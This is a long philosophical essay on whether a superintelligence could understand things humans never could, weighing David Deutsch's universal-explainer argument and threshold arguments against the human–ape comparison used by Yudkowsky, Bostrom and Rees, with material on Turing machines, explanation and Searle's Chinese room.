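# Universal explainers and one-time thresholds: could anything stand to humans as humans stand to apes?

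## The comparison with apes and what a gap in kind would be

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to build better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book gave "superintelligence" its usual definition.

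Writers usually convey how far a superintelligence would surpass humans with a comparison to animals, most often saying that it would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this comparison throughout MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning software, had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. Yudkowsky answered that this describes quite well how a human looks to a chimpanzee. Whenever Chollet gave a reason for a ceiling on intelligence, Yudkowsky asked whether the same reason would have ruled out humans, who have walked on the Moon even though the smartest chimpanzees build no rockets.

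Writers have made the comparison with different animals. Bostrom chose gorillas, the cosmologist Martin Rees chose monkeys, and critics of the comparison have answered versions with dogs, ants and goldfish. These critics reply that humans have already crossed the threshold that separates them from apes, and that there is no second threshold of that kind.

### Understanding, performance and control

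The comparison can mean that the AI would understand things people never could. Rees uses it in this sense in the New Statesman (2010), where he suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. In *What are the limits of human understanding*, he adds that people may be as unaware of some phenomena that matter for humanity's long-term future as a monkey is of the nature of stars.

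The comparison can also be about performance, with the AI doing what people do, but better and faster. Yudkowsky asks Chollet to imagine a brain a hundred times the size of John von Neumann's (the mathematician often cited as the quickest mind of the twentieth century) that also runs a million times faster. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain that their use of "smarter" doesn't require a precise level for each mind, only that AIs come to surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance.

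The comparison can also be a claim about control. The best-known version, on the Oxford Martin School's page for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and human fate would likewise come to depend on a superintelligent machine. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets Yudkowsky's comparison the same way, since humans, not chimpanzees, decide the future of chimpanzee life.

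A chess club shows how someone or something can have an advantage in performance, control or understanding without the other two. Suppose the club buys a program rated 3600, which Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) gives as an estimate for the best possible player. Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, the highest any person has reached, would have an expected score of about 1.5 percent against it. The program has an advantage only in performance. Chess is a finite game, so with enough time and paper the members could work through every line the program considers, and it has no say in how the club runs. The landlord has an advantage only in control. He plays badly and knows nothing about chess that the members don't, but he can sell the building and end the club. Now imagine a member who grasps some truth about the game that nobody else there could ever understand, however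 long she explained it. She thinks slowly, loses on time most evenings and holds no office, so her only advantage is in understanding.

### Gap in degree and gap in kind

Saying that one mind stands "above" another suggests that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Vinding describes a popular version of this scale, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the average human at 98, Einstein at 100 and future AI hundreds of points higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that such a scale exists. They take general intelligence to be the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine all those goals and environments into one number.

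Two minds differ in degree if they can grasp the same things given enough time, but one is faster, remembers more or has more skill. They differ in kind if one can grasp something that the other could never grasp, whatever its time and tools. More exactly, let G(M, r) be everything that a mind M can come to grasp with resources r, where r covers time, storage and tools. Mind A stands above mind B in kind if something belongs to G(A, r) for some r but to G(B, r) for no r, however large. If neither mind stands above the other in kind, but one gets further than the other with the same limited resources, they differ in degree.

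On this wording, a single concept that one mind can grasp and the other can't would be enough for a gap in kind. The gap could also run both ways, if each mind can grasp something the other can't. A gap in degree can be arbitrarily large. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds, but if the person could reach the same results in a million years, the difference is still one of degree.

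The LessWrong post *Are human brains universal* draws a similar contrast. Its writer imagines an AI that could solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human mathematicians, scientists and philosophers centuries. The writer grants that such an AI would be powerful, but says the step from humans to it doesn't feel as large as the step from chimpanzees to humans, because humans solve many problems that chimpanzees never will.

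A gap in knowledge can be mistaken for a gap in kind. Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody in 1517 who is shown a design for a compressor-based air conditioner. They could not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. Yudkowsky says that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees. On the definitions above, though, the gap between us and the person of 1517 is not one in kind, because a patient teacher could explain the relation and then the machine to them, which nobody has found a way to do for a chimpanzee.

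The definition also has to limit what counts as a tool. Paper, notation, computers and anything else that adds speed or storage should count, but a tool that rewrites the mind itself should not. The physicist David Deutsch, in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If those changes counted as a tool, the gap between apes and humans, which inspired the definition, would be only a difference in degree.

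Many disputes over where the line falls are about working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate a few items in mind at once. Most people run out of it when multiplying two three-digit numbers in their heads, but they can manage the calculation on paper. It is much less obvious whether paper would help with an idea that a person could understand only by holding all of it in mind at once.

### Turing machines and universality

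Deutsch and several of his allies draw their main support from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing reduced what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper to an idealised device, now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or marked with a symbol, and a head that sits on one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. A finite table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, what the head writes, which way it moves and what the next state is.

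A machine with only two rules can add one to a number. To add one to five, it starts with five strokes in a row on its tape and its head on the leftmost stroke. If the head is on a stroke, the machine leaves it alone and moves right. If the head is on a blank square, the machine writes a stroke there and stops. The tape then holds six strokes.

Turing discovered that a machine with a single fixed rule table can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. This universal machine starts with a description of another machine on its tape, next to that machine's input. It repeatedly looks up the rule the other machine would apply next and carries it out on the input. This gives the same result, usually more slowly. The description is in effect a program, and a universal machine can run any program. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can compute whatever a universal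 Turing machine can.

The novelist Greg Egan gives an everyday example in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He says his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. The one exception he makes is for tasks that require the computer to respond to outside events in real time.

Memory makes universality possible, as the limits of a weaker device show. A finite automaton has states and rules but no tape. An automaton with a hundred states cannot always check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by equally many closing brackets. Among the rows of 0 to 100 opening brackets, at least two must leave it in the same state. If the closing brackets that match one row then follow, it gives the same answer for both rows, so one answer is wrong. Adding states postpones this failure but cannot remove it. A machine with a tape avoids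 the problem because it can write down as much as it needs.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses this contrast in an early blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, to argue that computational power has a ceiling. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some do it more slowly. No further device would therefore be as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. The claim that nothing lies above the ceiling is an unproved thesis, but every workable general model of step-by-step calculation proposed so far computes the same things. Even universal machines have limits, since Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

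A brain has a finite number of cells and can store only a finite amount, so on its own it is like the automaton, with an enormous number of states. A person with a pencil and an endless supply of paper, however, can carry out any step that a universal machine would, with the brain acting as the head and rule table and the paper as the tape. Strictly, then, a brain is universal only when it has endless paper. The same goes for a laptop, which programmers call Turing-complete although its memory is finite.

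Deutsch calls brains "Turing-complete bits of hardware", but he adds that people are unlimited in the programs they can run only "apart from speed and memory capacity". Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer to solve than the universe will last. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the memory limit more weight than Deutsch does. The contributor argues that there is no jump to universality because neither humans nor AIs have infinite memory, and that finite memory limits which theories a mind can entertain.

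### The two arguments and the people who hold them

Deutsch's universal explainer argument starts from the claim that the brain is a computer. He holds that because brains are Turing-complete, they differ from the hardware of any other mind only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with technology. People can also create and understand explanations. In his view that ability has no higher form, so a person could come to understand anything that any entity could explain.

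Apes have no symbolic language and no technology that each generation improves on, while humans have both. The threshold argument, which does not rely on computation, is that a step from none to some can happen only once. Later minds could extend language, science and technology a great deal, but they could not repeat that first step.

Deutsch is the main defender of the universal explainer argument. A podcast summary by the Christian Transhumanist Association, *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, gives his conclusion in its broadest form, that no categorical difference separates people from any alien species or superintelligent AI. Vinding is the main defender of the threshold argument and calls crossing the threshold a "zero-to-one difference". He cites the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson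 argued that goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas humans understand abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general.

Egan believes that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being that reasons abstractly, and he supports this by analogy with Turing-completeness. He thinks that with patience and "a very large notebook", people could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell them.

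Aaronson's early post puts him on this side. The one idea he had real trouble with was that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. If a human thought at ten thousand times the normal speed, he wrote, the rest of us could still follow history, but only in extreme slow motion. In the same post he guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, describes himself as more impressed by the abilities of the language model GPT-3 than by its blunders. That bears on how soon capable machines would come, but does not change the argument about comprehension.

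Of the writers who find the comparison with apes apt, Rees disputes Deutsch's conclusion most directly. In his essay *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he accepts that any process is computable in principle but denies that being able to compute something amounts to insightful comprehension of it. Yudkowsky argues more from performance. He sees AlphaGo Zero and humans as learners that master wider and wider classes of problem, with no sharp boundary between them, and he finds no reason to think that the series stops with people. Bostrom's remark about gorillas concerns control, so even someone who accepted Deutsch's view of understanding would need to answer it separately.

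## Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers

Deutsch sets out his argument most fully in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and it rests on a theory of explanation. For Deutsch, an explanation is an account of what exists in the world and how it behaves, from which people's observations follow. Most explanations refer to something nobody sees directly. In his 2009 TED talk, *A new way to explain explanation*, he imagines early humans looking at the night sky and wondering what the stars are, trying to explain something they could see by something they couldn't. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that explanations start as guesses, which people then criticise and test.

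### Hard to vary, and reach

A guess can fit every observation and still be a bad explanation. Deutsch's main example in the book is the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, and a magic seed compels her to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. The myth accounts for winter, but a storyteller could change almost any part of it and still account for winter. Another god could abduct Persephone, or a contract could replace the seed. If a traveller reported that Australia is warm during the Greek winter, the storyteller could add that Demeter's grief chills only the places near her.

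The modern explanation is that the Earth spins on a tilted axis, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight during the half of the year when it leans towards the Sun. Nobody could patch this account in the same way. If both hemispheres had summer in July, the tilt theory would be false. Deutsch calls such an explanation "hard to vary" because every detail helps explain the phenomenon, so changing any of them would ruin the explanation.

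A short theory can still be easy to vary. "Everyone always acts out of self-interest" is short, but its defender can find a selfish motive behind anything a person does. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab gives an example from physics. Someone could invent gods whose quarrels exactly reproduce Newton's laws of motion, and someone else could invent different gods with the same result. No part of the equation F = ma can be replaced this way without changing the result.

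Some explanations also solve problems that their authors never had in mind, and Deutsch calls this their reach. The Earth's tilt explains both winter in Athens and the midnight sun in Norway, and it implies that any other tilted planet should have seasons too. Reach doesn't guarantee truth, since Newton's laws apply to both apples and planets but fail near the speed of light. Deutsch accepts that even the best theories may be false. Barnum's (2012) review of the book, also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues that this undermines some of Deutsch's firmer conclusions, because it is far from settled how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

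In the book, Deutsch concludes that human reach is "essentially the same as the reach of explanatory knowledge itself". He means that there are no barriers to understanding, not that people will ever understand everything. When the economist Tyler Cowen objected on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, that he would never be able to understand the distribution of prime numbers, Deutsch answered that nobody fully understands anything in that sense. He said that people can always understand a thing better than they do now, and that nothing in the universe limits how far their understanding can improve.

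### Jumps to universality

Deutsch connects this theory of explanation to minds through the jump to universality, a small change that turns a limited system into one covering its whole domain. His clearest example is numerals. The largest Roman symbol is M, for a thousand, so a scribe who wants to write a million must either write M a thousand times or invent a new sign. With place value and a zero, ten digits are enough to write every whole number. Repeated division by ten proves this. Dividing 365 by ten gives 36 with a remainder of 5, and dividing 36 by ten gives 3 with a remainder of 6, so the digits are 3, 6 and 5. Each division makes the number smaller, so the procedure finishes for any whole number.

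Alphabets are another example. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word, but an alphabet has signs for sounds, so it can spell any word its speakers could pronounce, including words nobody has used yet. The genetic code, in which groups of three DNA bases stand for amino acids, took its form when all life was microbial, but the same code is now used by both brewer's yeast and Beethoven, to take the Fourmilab review's examples.

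Computers made the jump more recently. Deutsch told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Half a century ago, the electronics in a washing machine could only run washing machines. Then general chips became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program one than to design a special circuit.

Each of these systems, whether made by people or by evolution, first served a local purpose and ended up with a small set of parts that can be combined without limit. The systems are also digital, meaning their symbols come from a fixed set with nothing in between. Deutsch considers this essential because small copying errors pile up in a continuous system, while a digital system can correct them. In *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall, he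 remarks that DNA would fall apart if a mutation altered less than one base pair (Naval, 2024).

Deutsch thinks that human minds made the same sort of jump, with explanation as the domain. A system is universal only over a particular domain. Place-value numerals cover the whole numbers, for example, but no finite row of digits gives the square root of two exactly. For numerals, we can state the domain and prove that the system covers it. Nobody has such a proof for explanation, which weakens the comparison, and Deutsch believes nobody could. He told Naval, in *The Deutsch Files I*, that creativity, knowledge and explanation are "fundamentally impossible to define", because a definition would confine them to a formal system, and real thinkers can step outside any such system. He also says that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range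 of human thought, without first having a theory of it. He offers his case as an argument and does not claim to have proved it.

### The six premises

The argument has six premises:

1. Brains are Turing-complete hardware.
2. The hardware of one mind can therefore differ from that of another only in speed and memory.
3. People can augment their speed and memory until they match any other entity.
4. No concept needs specialised hardware, because a computer could do the work of that hardware.
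5. The ability to explain comes in one jump, and there is no higher level above it.
6. To say that part of the world is inexplicable to people is to appeal to the supernatural.

Deutsch concludes that humans and AGIs have the same range. When Patel asked him about this, he said it means they are capable of the same types of cognition, including science and art and, in principle, falling in love and being good or evil.

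The strongest defence of premise 1 comes from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argues that the mind is literally a computer program, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. He told Walker that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any physical object can, and that a universal Turing machine can compute the same functions, though more slowly. A brain is a physical object, so some program on an ordinary computer could do whatever a brain does. The argument assumes that quantum theory is true and that the brain does not use unknown physics beyond it.

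It also shows only that computers can match brains, whereas premise 1 is about brains matching computers. The evidence for premise 1 is again the person with a pencil and endless paper.

If two minds can each run every program the other can, they can differ only in speed and memory capacity, so Premise 2 follows. A reader in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objects that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so people might be permanently stuck with built-in structures, such as the innate grammar the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed.

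Deutsch guesses that apes could be given a human intellect, which adds some force to this objection. He doesn't think their smaller memories would prevent it, because people use only part of their own memory at any one time. He pointed out that he wasn't using his ability to play the piano while he talked to Patel. But the ape would get its new mind through surgery, not lessons, so a brain might be able to run a program that it could never acquire through learning.

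Defenders of premise 3 usually point out that people already extend their memory with paper. Deutsch adds that if anyone built a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that this would be easy.

Premise 4 is a reply to Rees, who could grant that aliens have no advantage in speed or memory but still insist that their brains are adapted to concepts beyond quantum mechanics, as ours are to concepts that apes lack. Deutsch imagines people born without the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could take its place, giving these people the insight.

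The psychologist Steven Pinker, the other guest in Walker's conversation, doubts that such a replacement would preserve everything. He suggests that if chips replaced a person's neurons one by one, the body might keep acting normally with nobody there to feel anything. Deutsch thinks this amounts to believing in a mind separate from the body. Either way, the worry is more serious for love, which Deutsch also used as an example, than for mathematics, where we mostly care whether the person can now produce and follow the proofs.

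The implant raises another problem for the argument. One participant in the LessWrong discussion agrees that he could come to understand anything if new hardware merged with his brain slowly enough to become part of his mind. He doubts that his later self could explain what it knew to his present self, just as he couldn't have explained to his kindergarten self what group theory implies for semiconductors. The comparison isn't perfect, because a kindergarten child can grow up and study physics without an implant. But a device that supplies a missing kind of insight does more than add speed or storage. If people needed one to understand the aliens, they would have differed from the aliens in kind until the device changed them.

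### One jump, or several levels?

Premise 5 includes the claim that there is no level above explanation. When Naval asked whether anything could be more intelligent than a general intelligence, Deutsch said no, because explanatory universality rests on Turing universality, which rests on physics. He said one could translate any superintelligence down to the level of a Turing machine and then back up to the level of explanations.

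The translation back up is the doubtful part. On Deutsch's account an ape's brain could run a human mind, yet apes explain nothing. A brain can therefore reach the computational ceiling while lacking the program for explaining. This means the ceiling can't settle how many grades of program there are below it. There might be two, as Deutsch thinks, one that explains nothing and one that can explain everything. But nothing about Turing machines rules out a third grade that can explain some things and never others. (Whether running a program would even give a person the understanding that goes with it is a separate problem.)

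Deutsch has a better defence, which is that explanations can do things evolution can't. Evolution produces a wing only through a long series of animals that each have to survive. An engineer can ask in one sentence whether an aeroplane's tailplane should be a single piece, and colleagues can criticise the idea without building a series of half-altered aeroplanes that crash. Evolution also can't produce a defence against asteroids, since impacts are millions of years apart and half a defence is no use to any animal in between. People can reach such designs without every intermediate stage having to work, and Deutsch told Naval that this is what being universal means: "We can get to any idea."

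If that is literally true, a higher level could add no new ideas. But the ability to leap doesn't show that every idea is within reach. A bishop in chess can cross the whole board in one move, but it can never reach half of the squares.

Premise 5 also makes the ability to explain all-or-nothing, so anyone who has produced one real explanation has all of it. Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that wants to get through a closed door. The cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the door handle, though it has never seen another cat or a human open the door that way. Patel said this looks like a guess followed by a test, and so like bounded creativity. If bounded creativity exists, human creativity could be bounded too.

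Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit also faces a pattern of trees it has never seen before, and avoids every one. The wolf's genes contain a sophisticated program that turns new input into suitable behaviour, and another wolf in the same circumstances would do the same. People telling a scary story about a wolf around a campfire need much less sophisticated programming than the wolf does for the chase, but only the story is creative. He thinks a program for jumping onto branches could also get a cat onto a door handle.

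Deutsch gave Cowen some evidence that animals act without knowing why. The primatologist Richard Byrne observed wild gorillas that had learned a series of hand movements for opening a difficult kind of nut. Some had lost the use of a thumb through injury, which made one movement pointless, but they still made it every time. In an experiment, squirrels went through all the motions of burying nuts on a concrete floor. Cowen remarked that people also repeat useless behaviour, such as borrowing at high interest rates. Deutsch answered that a person would at least have an explanation, perhaps a stupid one.

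These observations are good evidence that the gorillas and squirrels didn't understand those routines, but weaker evidence about Patel's cat, which did something new. Deutsch's point that another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances doesn't help his argument much. He thinks a person is a program running in a brain, and that program would also do the same thing again given exactly the same state and input, apart from random events. He may mean that wolves inherit a common program while each person builds much of their own. That would be a real difference, but then a trick that one cat worked out for itself, and other cats never do, would be evidence that the cat had built some of its own program too.

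Patel also said he couldn't imagine what ancestral situation would have given cats' genes the knowledge that jumping on a metal rod opens a door. Deutsch suggested that cats' ancestors might have needed elaborate programs to get through undergrowth. He may be right, but one can imagine some useful ancestral habit behind almost any clever thing an animal does. That makes his explanation easy to vary, which is a flaw by his own standard, at least until somebody identifies the inherited routine and finds out where it breaks down, as Byrne did with the gorillas.

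If the cat has a little creativity, Deutsch could still say that humans made a jump, just as tally marks and Roman numerals came before place value. But he could no longer infer that a being that can explain some things can explain everything. A Roman shopkeeper who never dealt with numbers above a few thousand would have had no reason to suspect that his numerals were limited.

Deutsch is more cautious about levels in the book than in his interviews. He writes that there could conceivably be other levels of universality between AI and a universal explainer, and perhaps separate levels for attributes such as consciousness. But these all seem to have arrived together in humans, and he knows of no plausible argument that they can be achieved separately, so he "tentatively" assumes that they can't. He told Naval that he doesn't think there are levels of personhood "in any serious sense". He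 allows that there might once have been people with so little memory, or such slow thoughts, that they took a day to work out a simple improvement to a trap, but he doubts it and would call it a hardware limitation. He guesses that the jump to universality happened only once, perhaps in *Homo erectus*.

Deutsch also told Cowen that there can't have been a discrete break, because evolution is gradual. In his reconstruction, the brain's capacity for memes (behaviours that individuals pick up from each other) grew quickly because the memes were so useful. Once a behaviour is complex enough, an animal can't copy it by imitation and has to guess its purpose, which already amounts to forming an explanation. A gradual process can still produce a sudden gain in reach, just as the small change of adding a zero greatly extends the reach of a numeral system. But a gradual process also makes it likely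 that some creatures could guess only a few purposes. The levels that Deutsch leaves open are all below a person or on the way to being one. To rule out a level above, he relies on the limit on computation and on the claim that anything beyond that limit would be supernatural.

### Does "beyond us" mean magic?

In the book, Deutsch argues against Rees that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both. If they lack something that no automation could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world isn't explicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Believing in an imaginary realm that only superhumans could explain would be no better than believing in the myth of Persephone. He made the same point to Cowen, saying that everything past the barrier to human understanding would be just as it would be if Zeus decided what happened there, and it would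 still affect us.

Deutsch is right that answering a particular puzzle with "human minds can't grasp that" explains nothing, and that we could say the same about any other puzzle. He illustrated this to Patel with the theory that Patel had just been replaced by a humanoid robot reciting pre-arranged lines. Patel couldn't refute the theory by denying it, because such a robot would deny it too.

Deutsch doesn't deny that there are limits, but he expects anyone who claims one to explain why it exists. Mathematicians have proved that some propositions are undecidable, and the proof lets us understand that limit. He said that even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists who couldn't calculate its values could still write it down and study its properties.

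Rees, however, wasn't using human limits to explain anything, and "inexplicable" can mean two things. It can mean that no mind anywhere could explain something, perhaps because it follows no laws, and that does resemble an appeal to Zeus. It can also mean that something follows laws that aliens could understand but humans can't. Chimpanzees, for example, will never understand radioactivity, even though it isn't supernatural.

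Deutsch could reply that chimpanzees are the wrong comparison because they explain nothing. (He told Cowen that "everything is incomprehensible to a cat".) People do explain things, so on his view nothing is beyond their understanding. But this reply assumes premise 5, that a mind that can explain some things can explain anything, so premise 6 gives premise 5 no independent support.

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan calls Rees's view the more scientific one, because natural selection designed human beings to reproduce and not to understand black holes. This gives a reason for a limit, as Deutsch asks, but a weak one, because what evolves for one use can work for others. The genetic code, for example, evolved in microbes and still works in whales. People have also learned a great deal about black holes, although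 selection didn't prepare them to. Horgan adds that most physicists can't make sense of quantum mechanics, and that very few accept the many-worlds interpretation, which Deutsch finds obvious. This shows that the subject is hard and that physicists disagree about it, but not that any of them is incapable of understanding it.

Deutsch admitted to Patel that his position is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. Rees's suggestion is also hard to test. As a participant in the LessWrong discussion notes, nobody can name a thing that humans can't think of, and the most anyone could notice is confusion. Suppose a machine kept producing results that people could check, but generations of scientists failed to find out why they held. Rees would take this as support, while Deutsch could say that they hadn't found the explanation yet. To be persuaded that there is a limit, Deutsch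 would need an argument that explains why it exists, as Turing's proof does for computation, and nobody has produced one for human understanding.

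## Does universal computation give universal understanding?

Aaronson and Egan come close to Deutsch's conclusion with much less machinery. They use no theory of explanation, only Turing's discovery that one fixed machine can imitate all the others. In steps, the inference is:

1. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program.
2. Any mind, alien or artificial, is running some program when it thinks.
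3. So a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out every step that mind goes through.
4. So a person can understand whatever that mind understands.

Line 1 holds if we ignore how long the work would take. Line 2 assumes that thinking is computable, which Rees also accepts. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. The dispute is about line 4, which replaces "carry out" with "understand".

### Slow motion and a large notebook

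Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in 2008 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that people would upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson granted that this might happen eventually, but he thought the limit on computational power would keep even those future minds comprehensible, so that we could understand the history they made if we replayed it slowly enough.

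If a human thought ten thousand times faster, as in Aaronson's example, the rest of us would need about fourteen months to go through an hour of that person's thought. We would still expect to follow it, because that person thinks the way we do. It is less clear that slowing down would help us follow a mind that works differently. Someone who speaks no Hungarian won't understand a Hungarian film by playing it at a tenth of the speed. They could learn Hungarian, but Aaronson's argument doesn't show whether there is always something we could learn that would let us understand a different kind of mind.

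Egan gave his version when the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford asked him about Freud's claim that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud himself had each dealt a blow to human pride. Egan replied that the threshold of abstract reasoning, which humans have already crossed, sets a limit to such blows. In *Interview with Greg Egan* he says only that he suspects "something broadly similar" to Turing's result applies to minds. He thinks that all reasoners share a basic set of general-purpose tools, and that aliens would differ from us in speed and in how many facts they have available.

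Egan gives some of his reasons in the interviews on his website, which include Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997) and Blackford's. He told Blackford that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of general relativity. He thinks scientists working with advanced concepts are mostly doing fairly simple things with unfamiliar ideas. In another interview he says he hates the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become incomprehensible to us.

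A person could use Egan's notebook to simulate the alien's mind symbol by symbol, or to take notes while the alien taught. Turing's result guarantees that the simulation is possible, but it is unclear whether the person would understand anything by doing it. Successful teaching would produce understanding, but Turing's result doesn't guarantee that the teaching would succeed. Egan seems to have teaching in mind, since he talks about coming to grips with whatever the aliens "had to say".

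One of Blackford's readers found support for this in the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could have no good reason to call something a language if we couldn't translate it. The reader wrote that if the aliens are thinking, they must be translatable. Davidson's argument is more persuasive about a language we can't translate at all than about one we can mostly translate. Adults and small children understand most of what they say to each other, even though the children don't know what a mortgage is. The children learn later, so the example doesn't prove a permanent gap, but it does show that two speakers can translate each other well without sharing every concept.

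### A chimpanzee with a pencil

In his 2008 post *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed some insights are out of reach without a brain of sufficient size and design. The post begins with a character from Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has mastered higher mathematics, written hundreds of comic operas and understood consciousness, and is now happily carving his 162,329th table leg. Yudkowsky thought that a future with so little left to discover reflected Egan's belief that humans can understand anything that can be understood. Some readers objected that in the novel a program picks the character's hobbies at random, so the table legs don't show that he had run out of harder problems.

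The main objection from Yudkowsky's side is that the inference from universal computation to universal understanding proves too much. Some universal machines have only 22 rules. If a trainer with unlimited patience taught a chimpanzee to follow them, the chimpanzee could, with enough paper, simulate Einstein's brain working out general relativity. If carrying out the steps were enough for understanding, the chimpanzee could understand general relativity, which hardly anyone would accept. Anyone who did accept it would have to put chimpanzees on an equal footing with us, so our being on an equal footing with a superintelligence would be no comfort.

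Another of Blackford's readers used the weaker example of an earthworm, saying that earthworms also have neurons and so ought to be able to understand us. But having neurons doesn't make an animal universal, and nobody has suggested how to get an earthworm to follow a rule table.

No real person would finish the simulation, and the argument sets patience aside for her, so a defender can't object that no real chimpanzee would keep at it. A better reply is that the person would wonder what the symbols meant. She could look back over her pages, notice patterns and ask what they were for, while the chimpanzee would only wait for the next banana. This is a real difference, but it can't come from Turing-completeness, because both can run the same programs.

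Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. He would bet against anyone training a chimpanzee to solve one, and thinks it even less likely that a chimpanzee would understand ideas such as parity. Parity explains why some arrangements can never be solved. For example, no series of face turns can swap just two pieces and leave the rest in place. As a child, Yudkowsky tried to solve a cube on and off for months, then got a book of move sequences from the library and discovered that someone had taken his cube apart and put it back together in an impossible position. A chimpanzee that had somehow learned every sequence in the book could keep trying them on that cube forever, while someone who understood parity would know to stop.

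Yudkowsky's post leaves for another time the more ambitious claim that there is no maximum, and that minds above ours would have insights closed to us. He calls it a deep topic and mentions the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can take on a blank tape before stopping. For five states the answer is 47,176,870. This was only a conjecture when he wrote, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. A person working without sleep at one step a second could carry out that run by hand in about eighteen months. Proving that it was the record took decades, because it required finding out which of the other five-state machines ever stop. So running a small program can be far easier than understanding it. But the problem is not evidence of a level above ours, because no computable procedure gives the answer for every number of states,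 and that limit applies to a superintelligence too.

### Who understands in the Chinese room?

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known case of someone who runs a program without understanding its inputs or outputs. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses an English rule book to choose which symbols to write in response. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, even for a computer.

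Many philosophers answer Searle with the systems reply, which says that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the slips of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that he memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head. No part of the system is then outside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head now contains two systems, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese. If we asked the English speaker, in English, what the last Chinese story was about, he wouldn't know.

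Aaronson, Egan and Deutsch all think that machines could have minds, so the systems reply supports their view against Searle's. In his post, Aaronson calls Searle's position a philosophical dead end. Egan said in 1998 that computers with the same built-in tools, flexibility and education as people would be as conscious as any human being. Suppose the person in the room is simulating an alien physicist. If Searle is right, nothing in the room understands the alien physics. If the systems reply is right, the system understands it but the person doesn't. Line 4 fails either way, because the simulation doesn't give the person the alien's understanding.

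Working memory may explain why the clerk learns so little. Another reader of Blackford's blog, Harald Striepe, thought that grasping a complicated relationship takes enough working memory to model many of its parts at once, whereas a clerk needs only one rule and one symbol at a time.

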